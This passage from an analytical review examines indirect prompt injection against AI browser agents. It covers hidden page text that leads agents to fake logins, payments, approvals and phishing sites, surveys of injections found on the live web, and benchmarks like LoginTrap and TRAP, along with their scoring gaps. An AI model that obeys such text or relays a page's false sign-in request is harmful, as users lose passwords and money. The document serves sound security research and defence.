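Microsoft told Radware that it had passed the findings to the responsible product team. OpenAI, through Bugcrowd, classified the report as "Not Applicable". When the researchers tried again later, the attack no longer worked on either product. They think both vendors had blocked the particular routes they used.

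### Is it just a malicious file?

OpenAI's reasons are public only through Radware's account of what Bugcrowd passed on. OpenAI apparently held that Radware had not shown how its attack differed from other scenarios in which someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file. Radware's researchers answered that in their attack the victim starts the conversation, is waiting for the answer, and gets the link from a system they already trust. They added that the assistant can tailor the lure to the user's task. They received no further reply.

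OpenAI has a point. The attacker has to get a document or email in front of the victim, just as in ordinary phishing, and the theft happens on a page where the victim chooses to type. A vendor can't treat every way of fooling its customers as a flaw in its software. The researchers' answer is mostly a claim about psychology, that people are less suspicious of an assistant they have just asked for help. They may well be right, but their demonstration can't establish this because they played the part of the user themselves.

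However, regardless of how trusting people are, Radware's attack differs from a malicious file in when the fake page is created. A malicious file normally exists before it reaches the victim, so a mail filter or virus scanner has a chance to recognize it. Radware's document contained sentences but no code, and the assistant wrote the fake checkout page inside the vendor's own product, after any scan of the document. OpenAI can therefore control whether ChatGPT produces a downloadable page with a password field after reading a stranger's text, whereas it has no control over the files that strangers email to each other. Radware recommends restrictions of this kind, and the attack's later failure suggests that some such measure is feasible.

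The classification also fits poorly with OpenAI's own view, published the same year, that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering. If that is right, a program that sets reports aside because the last step is persuasion will miss many important attacks. But "Not Applicable" is a decision about what a vulnerability program covers, and often about whether it pays a reward, so it doesn't prove that nobody at the company worked on the problem.

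The HashJack and ChatGPhish cases involve the same disagreement. Vulnerability programs assess reports by what an attacker can make the software do. When the software only displays a sentence and a person then acts on it, a vendor can honestly say that the attacker made the software do very little.

### Approvals, payments and forged windows

The closest case to a false approval request is Cato Networks' *WebPromptTrap* (Waizel and Aviv, 2026), which tested the chat mode of BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. A legitimate-looking web article contained hidden hostile text. When the agent summarized the article, the summary led the user to approve an authorization step. The Hacker News (2026) reports that BrowserOS 0.32.0 contains a patch.

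WebPromptTrap matters despite BrowserOS's small user base because the attacker only needs the user to approve a step. In the other cases the attacker wants the user to hand something over, such as a password, and the user may hesitate before typing it. Approving a step takes one click and doesn't feel like revealing a secret. In information-flow terms, an untrusted page both prompted the endorsement and supplied the explanation of what it was for.

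Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested Comet on a login and a payment in August 2025. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes an email that claimed to be from an investment manager at Wells Fargo but came from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals were running at the time. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, "prompted the user to enter credentials", and helped fill in the form. The user never saw the sender's address or chose to open the link.

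Press reports changed an important detail of Guardio's account. The Hacker News' *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025) and iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* both report that Comet entered the login details itself, which would be a leak. In Guardio's account, the agent relayed a request for those details to the user. Guardio ran the test, so its account is the better evidence.

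For the payment test, the researchers built a fake Walmart shop with no hidden instructions on the page and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Over several runs, Comet sometimes refused because something seemed wrong. In other runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking, or stopped and asked the user to finish the checkout.

Stopping to ask is how the safeguard should work, and it is clearly better than paying a thief without asking. But by then the agent has found the watch, put it in the cart and reported that only the payment is left. It has missed every sign that the shop is fake, so it can't mention any of them. The user sees a fraudulent shop's payment request, recommended by their own assistant. Guardio didn't examine whether people would pay at that point, and it reports no response from Perplexity and no later retest.

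In November 2026 Check Point, also a security company, described an attack that imitated ChatGPT's own interface. Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian news report *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции* that the weakness was in the feature that previews web pages inside a chat. The researchers used it to open a window that announced a fake ChatGPT update and offered a program to download. In the desktop app, the window had the ChatGPT icon. They also showed that they could log the user out, after which an attacker could present a fake login page. The attack had to start from a malicious prompt, a customized version of ChatGPT or a shared conversation, so an agent could not have triggered it just by reading a web page.

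The same weakness let the researchers send a conversation to an outside server while Lockdown Mode was on. OpenAI told them on September 18 that it had removed the permissions responsible, and they confirmed that the attack no longer worked. OpenAI handled this case differently from Radware's, probably because Check Point could identify a specific technical barrier that had failed. Putting important questions in a separate window, outside the model's control, may not protect users, because attackers may be able to imitate the window too.

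### How much one demonstration proves

A working demonstration proves that an attack was possible at least once, on one version of one product. This is enough to justify a fix, and it can also disprove a general claim. ChatGPhish and HashJack, for example, proved that major assistants do not always show users where an alert came from.

A public demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. None of these researchers reports how many attempts failed before or after the one in the screenshots. Guardio comes closest, noting that Comet behaved differently from run to run, but it gives no counts. When iTnews tried shopping with Comet, the browser filled a cart but would not complete the checkout with payment and personal details. Both accounts can be true, since the same agent may behave differently on another day or at another shop. Reporting that an agent "falls for" a scam hides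 this variation.

The results also go out of date quickly. Simonovich tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and browser versions from the summer of 2025, which vendors have since replaced or updated. Radware's attack no longer worked when it was retested. But a fix for one route may not block the next. Within a few months, Permiso's work on Copilot led to ChatGPhish, which used a web page instead of an email.

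Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products. Simonovich's article ends by recommending Cato's products, and Guardio mentions that its own detection engine catches the scams that worked on Comet. Such companies have good reason to publish the attacks that worked, give them memorable names and leave out the failures, though Simonovich does report that HashJack failed on two products. The commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and in several cases the assistants' vendors have confirmed them. A Google engineer reproduced HashJack, and Microsoft and Perplexity changed their products because of it. These vendors also have an interest in low severity ratings, and the public knows their reasoning mostly through the researchers they disagreed with.

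These demonstrations do not show that criminals use the technique. Microsoft's record of the Copilot flaw lists no exploitation, and Check Point reported no real attacks. Guardio's bank test used a real phishing page, but its makers had built it for human visitors, and it worked on an agent unchanged.

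## What has been found on the live web

Thousands of public web pages contain text written for AI agents, but very little of the text researchers have found would lead an agent to phish its user. Website owners wrote most of the text to disrupt or turn away bots that collect their content. Some pages try to make agents pay for something, and a few try to send the user to another site.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

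Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no other site links to.

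The researchers first searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They found 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected representative pages, and checked the rest individually. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (technical information sent with a page) without further review, because standard headers are very unlikely to contain such phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections, about half of the matches.

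Only the Common Crawl results can show how common injections are, because the team searched the other two services specifically for matching pages. Common Crawl had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages came from 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. The host count for all three sources, 2,042, is less informative because half of those hosts carry nearly the same text, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed string forever.

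Site operators put 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar posts by users. An attacker could use such a post to get the false sign-in notice onto an honest shop's page.

### What the text is meant to do

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by meaning and labeled the aim of each group. One injection can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

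| Aim | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Improve the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extract secrets from the model | 13 | 0.1% |

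Pages that try to disrupt AI agents mostly tell them to produce random or endless output. Others try to detect bots. For example, a job posting might tell any AI that writes an application to include a specific phrase that gives it away.

These categories don't separate text meant to reach the user from text meant only for the model, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The clearest user-directed group is the 1,262 injections (8.2% of the total) that tell the model to send the user to a particular website. Attempts to improve a reputation also target people, though less directly, because a biased recommendation only works if somebody believes it. Together the two groups make up 18.1% of the injections, or less if they overlap. Most of the rest were aimed only at the model's output or actions, although a few of the unclear cases may have been meant for the user.

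Even 8.2% is misleadingly high, because all 1,262 injections were on one website. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes a live site with very similar text that directs users to the site itself. If this is the same site, the largest group of user-directed injections probably comes from a publisher trying to win back readers who would otherwise see only a summary. The categories and table of real examples published by Khodayari and colleagues include no requests for the user's password, payment or approval.

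Most of this text also fails to influence the model. The researchers had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. In some of the other runs, the injection failed only because the page was too long for the model.

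### What a search for phrases can find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task and that subtle persuasion is rare. This result partly reflects their search, because they looked for phrases that people use to replace a model's task.

The false sign-in notice from the coffee-machine example contains none of those phrases. An honest shop shows the same sentence when a session really has expired, so no list of phrases could identify the false one. A human reviewer would also need to know whether the session had expired. The researchers reasonably describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections, but it hardly measures relayed requests that rest on a false statement.

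### Why other counts differ

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports on Google's search of the same archive. Google's Gemini model sorted the pages that matched known phrases, and people reviewed the results. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) is by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and draws on the company's own security data.

| Team | Where it looked | How it found injections | What it published |
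|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, Censys, Shodan | 3,963 phrases, then human review | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | Known phrases, then Gemini, then human review | Categories and a trend, but no total |
| Unit 42 | Its own security data | Not described in detail | Percentages and 12 cases, but no total |
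| Sewani | Live sites in Forcepoint's data | Four trigger phrases, then analysis of context | 10 pages |

Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and text meant to keep AI agents away. It found only a few attempts to steal data, none of them sophisticated. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were.

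Unit 42 classifies 14.2% of its cases as attempts to destroy data, while only 1% of the injections in the larger study contained destructive commands or anything similar. A security company's data probably includes more malicious sites than a general web archive does. Unit 42 also rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed, so an instruction for an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would follow it. Google saw similar text and judged most of it to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

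The two studies also differ on how often people can see the text. Unit 42 reports that 37.8% of its cases used visible text. In the larger study, 236 of the 15,387 injections, or 1.5%, were confirmed as visible. About half of all the injections in that study were in HTTP headers, which never appear on screen. The researchers opened pages in a browser to check whether a person could read the injections in the ordinary page text. Unit 42 doesn't describe a similar check. This matters for relayed requests because a browser agent that works from screenshots or on-screen text would probably never receive a header.

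Adding the counts together would count some sites twice. For example, a site that asks for a $5,000 transfer is on both Unit 42's and Sewani's lists.

### Pages that ask for money

Four of Unit 42's 12 cases involve payments. The text tells an agent to donate money, buy running shoes, send $5,000, or sign the user up for a paid plan. The paid-plan case is closest to a relayed request because the agent is supposed to send the user to a subscription page and start a Google login.

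*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by another security company, Zscaler, also lists the running-shoe site and links it to a group of at least ten sites that target agents. One of these sites imitates the documentation for programming software and claims that a $3 license will fix an error. Hidden text tells the agent to buy the license, and human visitors see the same payment options.

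Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could pay without approval and had no spending limit, in a test environment without real money, and four of them paid. In a product that asks before paying, the same page would lead the agent to tell a developer that a $3 license will fix the error and ask for approval. Many developers would probably agree to such a small amount in the middle of a task. Whether an injection like this targets the model or the user can therefore depend on the product, so any estimate of the share of injections aimed at people is approximate.

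Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contains hidden instructions for models to present it as the official one, including to people who want to log in. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model rated the fake as legitimate. Without the real site, two models did, each under different conditions. An assistant that made this mistake could send its user to the fake site, which could then phish them in the ordinary way.

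### What a crawl misses

Common Crawl doesn't cover pages behind a login, most social media, or email, so it misses many of the places where an agent works with a user's own accounts. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. A crawl would also miss attacks like HashJack, which put the hostile text in the link instead of on the page.

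A website can also show one version of a page to AI agents and another to everybody else, so the crawler would archive the harmless version. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to the pages with injections in their ordinary text, about a third of those injections were gone. Some owners had presumably changed the page or taken down an old listing. Because a site might also have hidden the text from automated browsers, the researchers checked again by hand in a normal browser. That check would still miss a site that shows the text only to AI agents.

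The search could also miss text in images, non-English text, and wording that wasn't on the list. A phishing page that is online for only a few days may never get into the archive.

The average rate across the web can also be misleading because agents don't open pages at random. Both campaigns that Zscaler found used tricks to rank higher in search results. One page in 124,000 could be enough if it is the page an agent finds when it looks up a particular error message.

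### Has anybody lost money this way?

None of these teams identifies a user who lost a password or money because an agent relayed a web page's request. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the closest well-documented case. Alex Rivlin searched Google for a cruise line's phone number, and Google's AI summary highlighted an impostor's number. Rivlin called it, gave his card details and agreed to pay $768 for a shuttle. The next day he noticed suspicious charges and canceled the card, and he did not have to bear the cost.

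Scammers typically post such numbers on review sites and message boards as a company's real contact details. They don't need to give the AI any instructions, because it may repeat a false statement that appears in enough places. Rivlin's case differs from a relayed request because the AI didn't ask him for anything. It answered his question, and he gave his card details to a person on the phone. The Free Press Journal's *Warning* reports secondhand that a 65-year-old lost more than $3,000 in a similar case.

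A loss through a relayed request would be harder to recognize. The victim would say the assistant had asked them to sign in, but might not know which pages it had read. The bank's records would show a payment the customer had approved, and the website's would show a login with the correct password. If the thief waited a few weeks before using the password, the victim might not connect the theft with the assistant.

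Even in Rivlin's case, the record is mostly about the AI products. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187* names Google and ChatGPT but none of the pages that supplied the number. OpenAI told The Washington Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had used seemed to be gone.

Incident records can also include losses that nobody has confirmed. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the two campaigns Zscaler found as "resulting in financial losses". The only payments by models that Zscaler reported were in its own tests. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than this scam asked for. Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier attacks.

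The companies that run the assistants are in the best position to find real cases, because they may have both the conversation and the pages that the agent read. They could compare reports of stolen accounts with what their agents had asked the account holders to do. They would still need the page as the agent saw it to work out which sign-in requests were false.

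## Red-team tests of agents

Researchers have no confirmed victims to count, so they estimate the risk by red teaming, which means attacking a system to learn how it fails. To test a browser agent, they give it an ordinary task, put hostile text on a page it will read, and record what it does. The attack success rate depends on which outcome they count as a success.

These rates are low for the newest models, and Anthropic has reported a rate of zero in one browser test. But testers usually count harmful actions that the agent takes by itself, so an agent that reads a false sign-in notice and asks its user for the password may well pass such a test.

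### The attacker's powers

Testers first have to decide what their attacker controls and knows. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) assumed an attacker with access to the model's internals, which their optimization algorithm requires. They attacked an agent running on Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, and got it to give away login credentials and click on ads. Attackers don't have that access to ChatGPT or Claude, so the result is better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical scammer could do.

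The attacker in LoginTrap controls a web page and a fake login page but doesn't know the user's task, the model or the agent's design. This is closer to ordinary phishing, where one page has to work on whoever visits it.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* instead limits the attacker's control of the page. According to the TRAP website, its designers chose existing copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Amazon, LinkedIn, Upwork and DoorDash because ordinary users can write on much of those sites, for example in profiles and reviews. Across six models, the attacks misled agents in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

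Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Small changes to the interface or the context often doubled the success rate, and this finding may hold for longer. A model's score on one version of a page is therefore weak evidence about a slightly different version.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A fixed test set uses the same hostile pages for every model. This makes comparisons fair and lets other researchers repeat the test. But developers can train their models to resist those attacks or similar ones, and real attackers can change their wording when it stops working.

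*MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive testing system that follows an agent's behavior during a run and revises the attack after a failure. The system found 44 new attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another. The researchers also report a phishing scenario tailored to agents.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its system card, the developer's account of the model's tests and risks. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

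The success rate rose from 17.8% to 78.6% more slowly than it would have if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.822<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.993), but the measured rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts. The average probably combines some scenarios in which the attack succeeded quickly with others in which it never did.

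It is unclear which of these numbers matters most for users. A hostile page usually gets one chance per visit, which seems to make the single-attempt rate more relevant. But an attacker can buy the same product, test attacks on it in private, and publish only the version that worked. The user then faces the best of many attempts, at least until the vendor updates the model.

### Copies of websites and missing users

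Most testers work on copies of websites because hostile text on a real site could affect real visitors, and changes to the site between runs make results hard to compare. Johnson and colleagues are an exception, and report high success rates across real websites.

A copy of a web page can preserve its text and layout, but not everything an agent might use to detect a trick. The web address may be different, and the user has no real account or history with the site. Depending on the product, testing on a copy could overstate or understate how easily the agent is fooled in ordinary use.

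Most of these tests have no user, which is the more serious gap for relayed requests. The tester writes the task at the start, and the agent works until it finishes or runs out of steps. If the agent asks a question, no person is there to be fooled by it, even in tests that simulate a user, as SIEVE does.

### How testers score a question to the user

BrowseSafe, a 2025 paper by researchers at Perplexity, says browser agents are dangerous because "the model has the power to act, not just to answer". Security Boulevard (2026) quotes this and gives examples of a breach, such as an agent opening a phishing site or forwarding internal emails. These are more serious than a chatbot writing something rude, which is only embarrassing.

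A relayed request fits neither side of that division, because the agent only gives an answer, but that answer can lead the user to do the damage. Tests for harmful actions by the agent will miss this, as the scoring rules of several tests show.

| Test | What counts as a successful attack | How a misleading question to the user scores |
|---|---|---|
| LoginTrap | The agent opens the false login page and enters private data | As a failed attack |
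| TRAP | The agent clicks an injected button or link and lands on a malicious site | As a failed attack |
| AgentDojo | The agent carries out the injected instruction | As a success only if the instruction was to mislead the user |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | A researcher shows a realistic way to expose a user's data | Possibly as a success, if the answer would expose data |

TRAP's rule for counting an attack as successful comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Trap Benchmark Reveals Vulnerabilities in Web Agents Powered by Large Language Models*, which reports 948 successful attacks under that rule. If an agent stops and passes the page's request to its user, both TRAP and LoginTrap count the run in the agent's favor, just as if the agent had ignored the page.

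AgentDojo is more flexible because each attack has its own goal. For example, in the recommendation attack, which Costa and colleagues left out of their count for FIDES, the agent only has to write a sentence. The same method could test a request for a password.

OpenAI describes the problem broadly enough to include relayed requests. In its example, an apartment listing tricks an assistant into recommending it, and OpenAI treats the bad recommendation as the result of a successful attack. By that standard, a false request for a password should also count. The bounty's standard is narrower, because the researcher has to show that user data could get out. Vendors and researchers can disagree about whether persuading a user meets that standard, as the earlier disputes over ChatGPhish and Radware's checkout page showed.

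A useful test would have to examine the agent's message to its user and record whether the request came from the page, whether the agent named the page, and whether it presented the page's claim as its own. Counting every question as a failure would penalize agents that do their job well, such as one that says, "This page is asking for your password, and I don't think it needs it," or one that asks for a login the task requires. Testers could then show the agents' messages to people and measure how many comply.

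### LoginTrap

LoginTrap, published in August 2026, is the closest of these tests to the false sign-in notice. Guo and colleagues tested whether a page could convince an agent that it had to log in to continue, and whether the agent would then hand over private information. The tasks were ordinary, such as finding a detail on a page or comparing items.

The researchers copied 80 web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information sites and paired them with 1,175 tasks from Mind2Web, an existing benchmark. Each run began in a fresh browser and allowed the agent at most five steps. The agent's background information included made-up personal details. An attack succeeded only if the agent went to a fake login page and typed those details into the form.

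The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Browser-Use, an open-source agent. On average, the agents clicked through to the false login page in 93% of runs and submitted the data in 86%. Within nine attempts (three tasks, each run three times), every page succeeded at least once against every model.

The gap between 93% and 86% came mainly from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. Guo and colleagues attribute it to interruptions, such as half-completed forms, runs that ended early, and agents that returned to the original task. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 more consistently finished what they started. Once a model accepts the login as part of its task, being better at finishing tasks makes it more likely to complete the login.

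The design of the agent had a similar effect. The researchers compared Browser-Use with two other agents, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern, all running GPT-4o, and the attack's success rate ranged from 68% to 89%. Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking progress. Guo and colleagues suggest that the progress check may help the attack, because a completed login looks like progress toward the goal.

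They also tried defenses in the user's task, in the agent's standing instructions, and in a layer that supervises its actions. All three reduced the leaks, but none stopped them entirely. The researchers conclude that a defense should check whether the user's task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. The login check would have caught the false notice about the coffee machines, since shops normally show prices to anyone. It would be less useful on a site where users often need to sign in.

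LoginTrap shows that agents readily accept a page's claim that a login is necessary. The agents already had the data and submitted it themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they would ask their users for passwords. For relayed requests, the 93% is arguably more informative than the 86%, because it measures how often the agent accepted the false claim enough to act on it. An agent that accepted the claim but had no password would probably ask the user, though it could also give up or look for another way.

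The rates would probably be lower in a current commercial product. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and open-source agents may lack the protections that vendors add to their own agents. The copied pages and the fake login pages also ran in the same local test environment, so an agent had less chance to notice a suspicious change in the web address.

### Seven agentic browsers

A browser can limit the damage even when a page misleads the model. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how well seven current browsers do this. They ran the tests at the University of Washington in January and February and published the results in April.

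The same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995, stops one website from reading or changing another that is open in the same browser. A malicious site in one tab can't read the account balance on a bank's site in the next. The policy also applies when one site appears inside another in a frame, as many advertisements do.

An agent can carry information from one site to another because it sees much of what the user sees. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all read the contents of frames from other sites, while Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without Agent Mode did not. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the user had typed and that the screen showed only as dots.

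This affects relayed requests as well as data theft. An agent that reads the whole page as one text may mistake a false sign-in notice in an advertisement for a notice from the shop, and could then tell the user that the shop requires a login. In an ordinary browser, the advertisement's frame keeps the advertiser from changing the shop's page, but it can't keep such an agent from confusing the advertisement's text with the shop's.

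Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. One website obtained content from another site embedded in it, and an embedded site also obtained content from the site embedding it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for a similar attack, but the researchers had no working injection for them. They tested by hand and report what each agent did, without success rates.

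Their basic test of obedience also favored the attacker quite heavily, because the user's own prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions, which were to enter some text. Atlas in Agent Mode complied. Claude, Comet and Gemini didn't, and the researchers attribute this to the models' training, which a more sophisticated attack might overcome.

Atlas without Agent Mode would enter the text only with the user's permission, so the page's instruction led to an approval request. In this case, though, the user had invited the agent to follow the page. The researchers note that requests for confirmation often stopped their simple attacks. But the user may be the attacker's actual target, and ending a test at the request assumes that the user would stop the attack.

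Roesner and Kohlbrenner have little trust in that barrier. They cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings and grow tired of permission prompts. Those studies concerned older software, such as browsers that show phishing warnings. Experiments with agents are needed to learn whether people pay more or less attention to an agent's questions.

The researchers also found that several agents combined information from different sites in their saved conversations, so a page could still mislead a user after it was closed. In a harmless test, they put statements about the animals a fictional Alice likes on different pages, and Comet later listed seven of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a user who visits a fake bank site and days later asks the agent for the bank's phone number. The agent might give the scammer's number, even without an injected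 instruction and with the fake site no longer open.

The researchers didn't test that case with a bank, but the agents did mix up sources. The University of Washington quotes Roesner as saying this probably happens when agents revise and compress their memory. An agent can lose track of which page a false detail came from, which would also defeat a warning that depends on naming the source. Tests that reset the browser before each task, as LoginTrap did, can't detect this.

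Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack, and the university says Perplexity declined it too. Anthropic and Firefox had not replied. OpenAI described the evidence accurately, since the researchers had deliberately avoided developing sophisticated injections. But the researchers were concerned that too much depends on the model resisting every injection, and they didn't need a better injection to show that.

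In the paper, the researchers recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On the project's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise only caution, and they rate the more limited agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later built a benchmark for this question, SOPBench, and found that existing agentic browsers frequently break the policy both under attack and in ordinary use. They also added an enforcement mechanism to BrowserOS, which they report works with little loss of usefulness or speed. Such a mechanism can stop an agent from moving a password between sites, but the user can still type one into the chat.

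### Vendors' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published attack success rates that have fallen quickly, though their tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser use, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
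| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect injection through material an agent reads | 3.77% |

The November figures come from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results for Opus 5. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% in the test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic says that, among its safety tests for agents, Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browser use.

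Anthropic has released newer models since then. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, finds that resistance to indirect injection improved again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card, which also covers prompt injection in agents.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI ran these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. TechRepublic points out that the percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is significantly more robust to injection than Sol.

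The table's results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is safer. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attack attempts and covers emails, files and code repositories as well as web pages. Anthropic's zero covers 129 browser scenarios. Each company also chose its own attacks, and a company with a stronger test attacker will report a worse number for an equally safe model.

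Google and Perplexity do not appear to have published comparable rates for their browsers. Parker's description of Chrome covers the protections around the agent but not how often attacks get through. BrowseSafe provides a benchmark and defenses, but no failure rate for Comet in actual use.

Outside testers provide some check on the vendors. One of Anthropic's system cards covers internal browser tests, external red teaming and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding attacks (Anthropic). A bounty can reveal approaches the company hadn't considered, but its success rate is hard to interpret because participants choose what to attack and may give up on difficult targets.

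The falling rates suggest that agents are less likely to relay a phishing request when a page commands them to. If the model ignores an instruction to ask for a password, the user never sees the question. The rates are weaker evidence about false statements that contain no command, and Anthropic's rate of zero may not cover them. If the attacker's goal in all 129 scenarios was an action, such as sending an email, an agent could relay a false sign-in notice every time and still score zero.

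### What zero failures can hide

Even a perfect score on a test that measures the right outcome leaves some uncertainty about how an agent will behave in use, which can matter when a product has many users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the uncertainty can be. Suppose that testers run an agent 200 times on pages with a false sign-in notice, and the agent never passes the request to the user. Let p be the true chance that it would do so on any one run. The chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians often set that chance to 5%:

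(1 − p)<sup>200</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/200</sup> ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

If agents read hostile pages 100,000 times and one user in five complies with a relayed request, there could be up to 100,000 × 0.015 × 0.2 = 300 victims. This is an upper limit, not a prediction, because the true rate could be far below 0.015, or even zero. The one-in-five compliance rate is invented, and experiments with people can replace it with a measured one.

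More clean runs lower the limit. A common shortcut estimates it by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, which gives 3/200 = 1.5% here. After 30,000 clean runs, the limit would be about 0.01%, and the same calculation would give at most two victims. For Anthropic's real result, the shortcut gives 3/129, or about 2.3%. That may be too high, because a scenario in which many attempts all fail is stronger evidence than a single clean run.

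The formula also assumes that the pages in the test resemble the pages agents will meet later. Real attackers look for pages that work, so their success rate could exceed the limit even if the testers made no mistakes. And testing an agent on 200 near-copies of one page provides less information than testing it on 200 different pages, because the agent may respond to every copy the same way.

A scoring error could matter more than any of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent passes the false request on to the user in 10% of runs, and the testers record those runs as safe stops because the agent took no harmful action. Their report would still show no failures in 200 runs. With the same 100,000 readings, and one user in five falling for the request, the expected number of victims would be 2,000.

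## Experiments on whether people notice

The calculation above assumed that one user in five complies with a relayed request, and there seems to be no measured figure to replace it yet. Related experiments have measured how often users notice that a manipulated agent has misled them, and how often they refuse an action the agent shouldn't take. In most of these experiments, people missed most of what the researchers had planted. They did considerably better in one study where the requests were few, truthful and in plain language.

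### HAT-Lab

The closest experiment is HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which Li and colleagues published in February 2026. It tests agent-mediated deception, in which an outsider deceives a person through that person's own agent. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. More than half of the participants used language models every day, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree.

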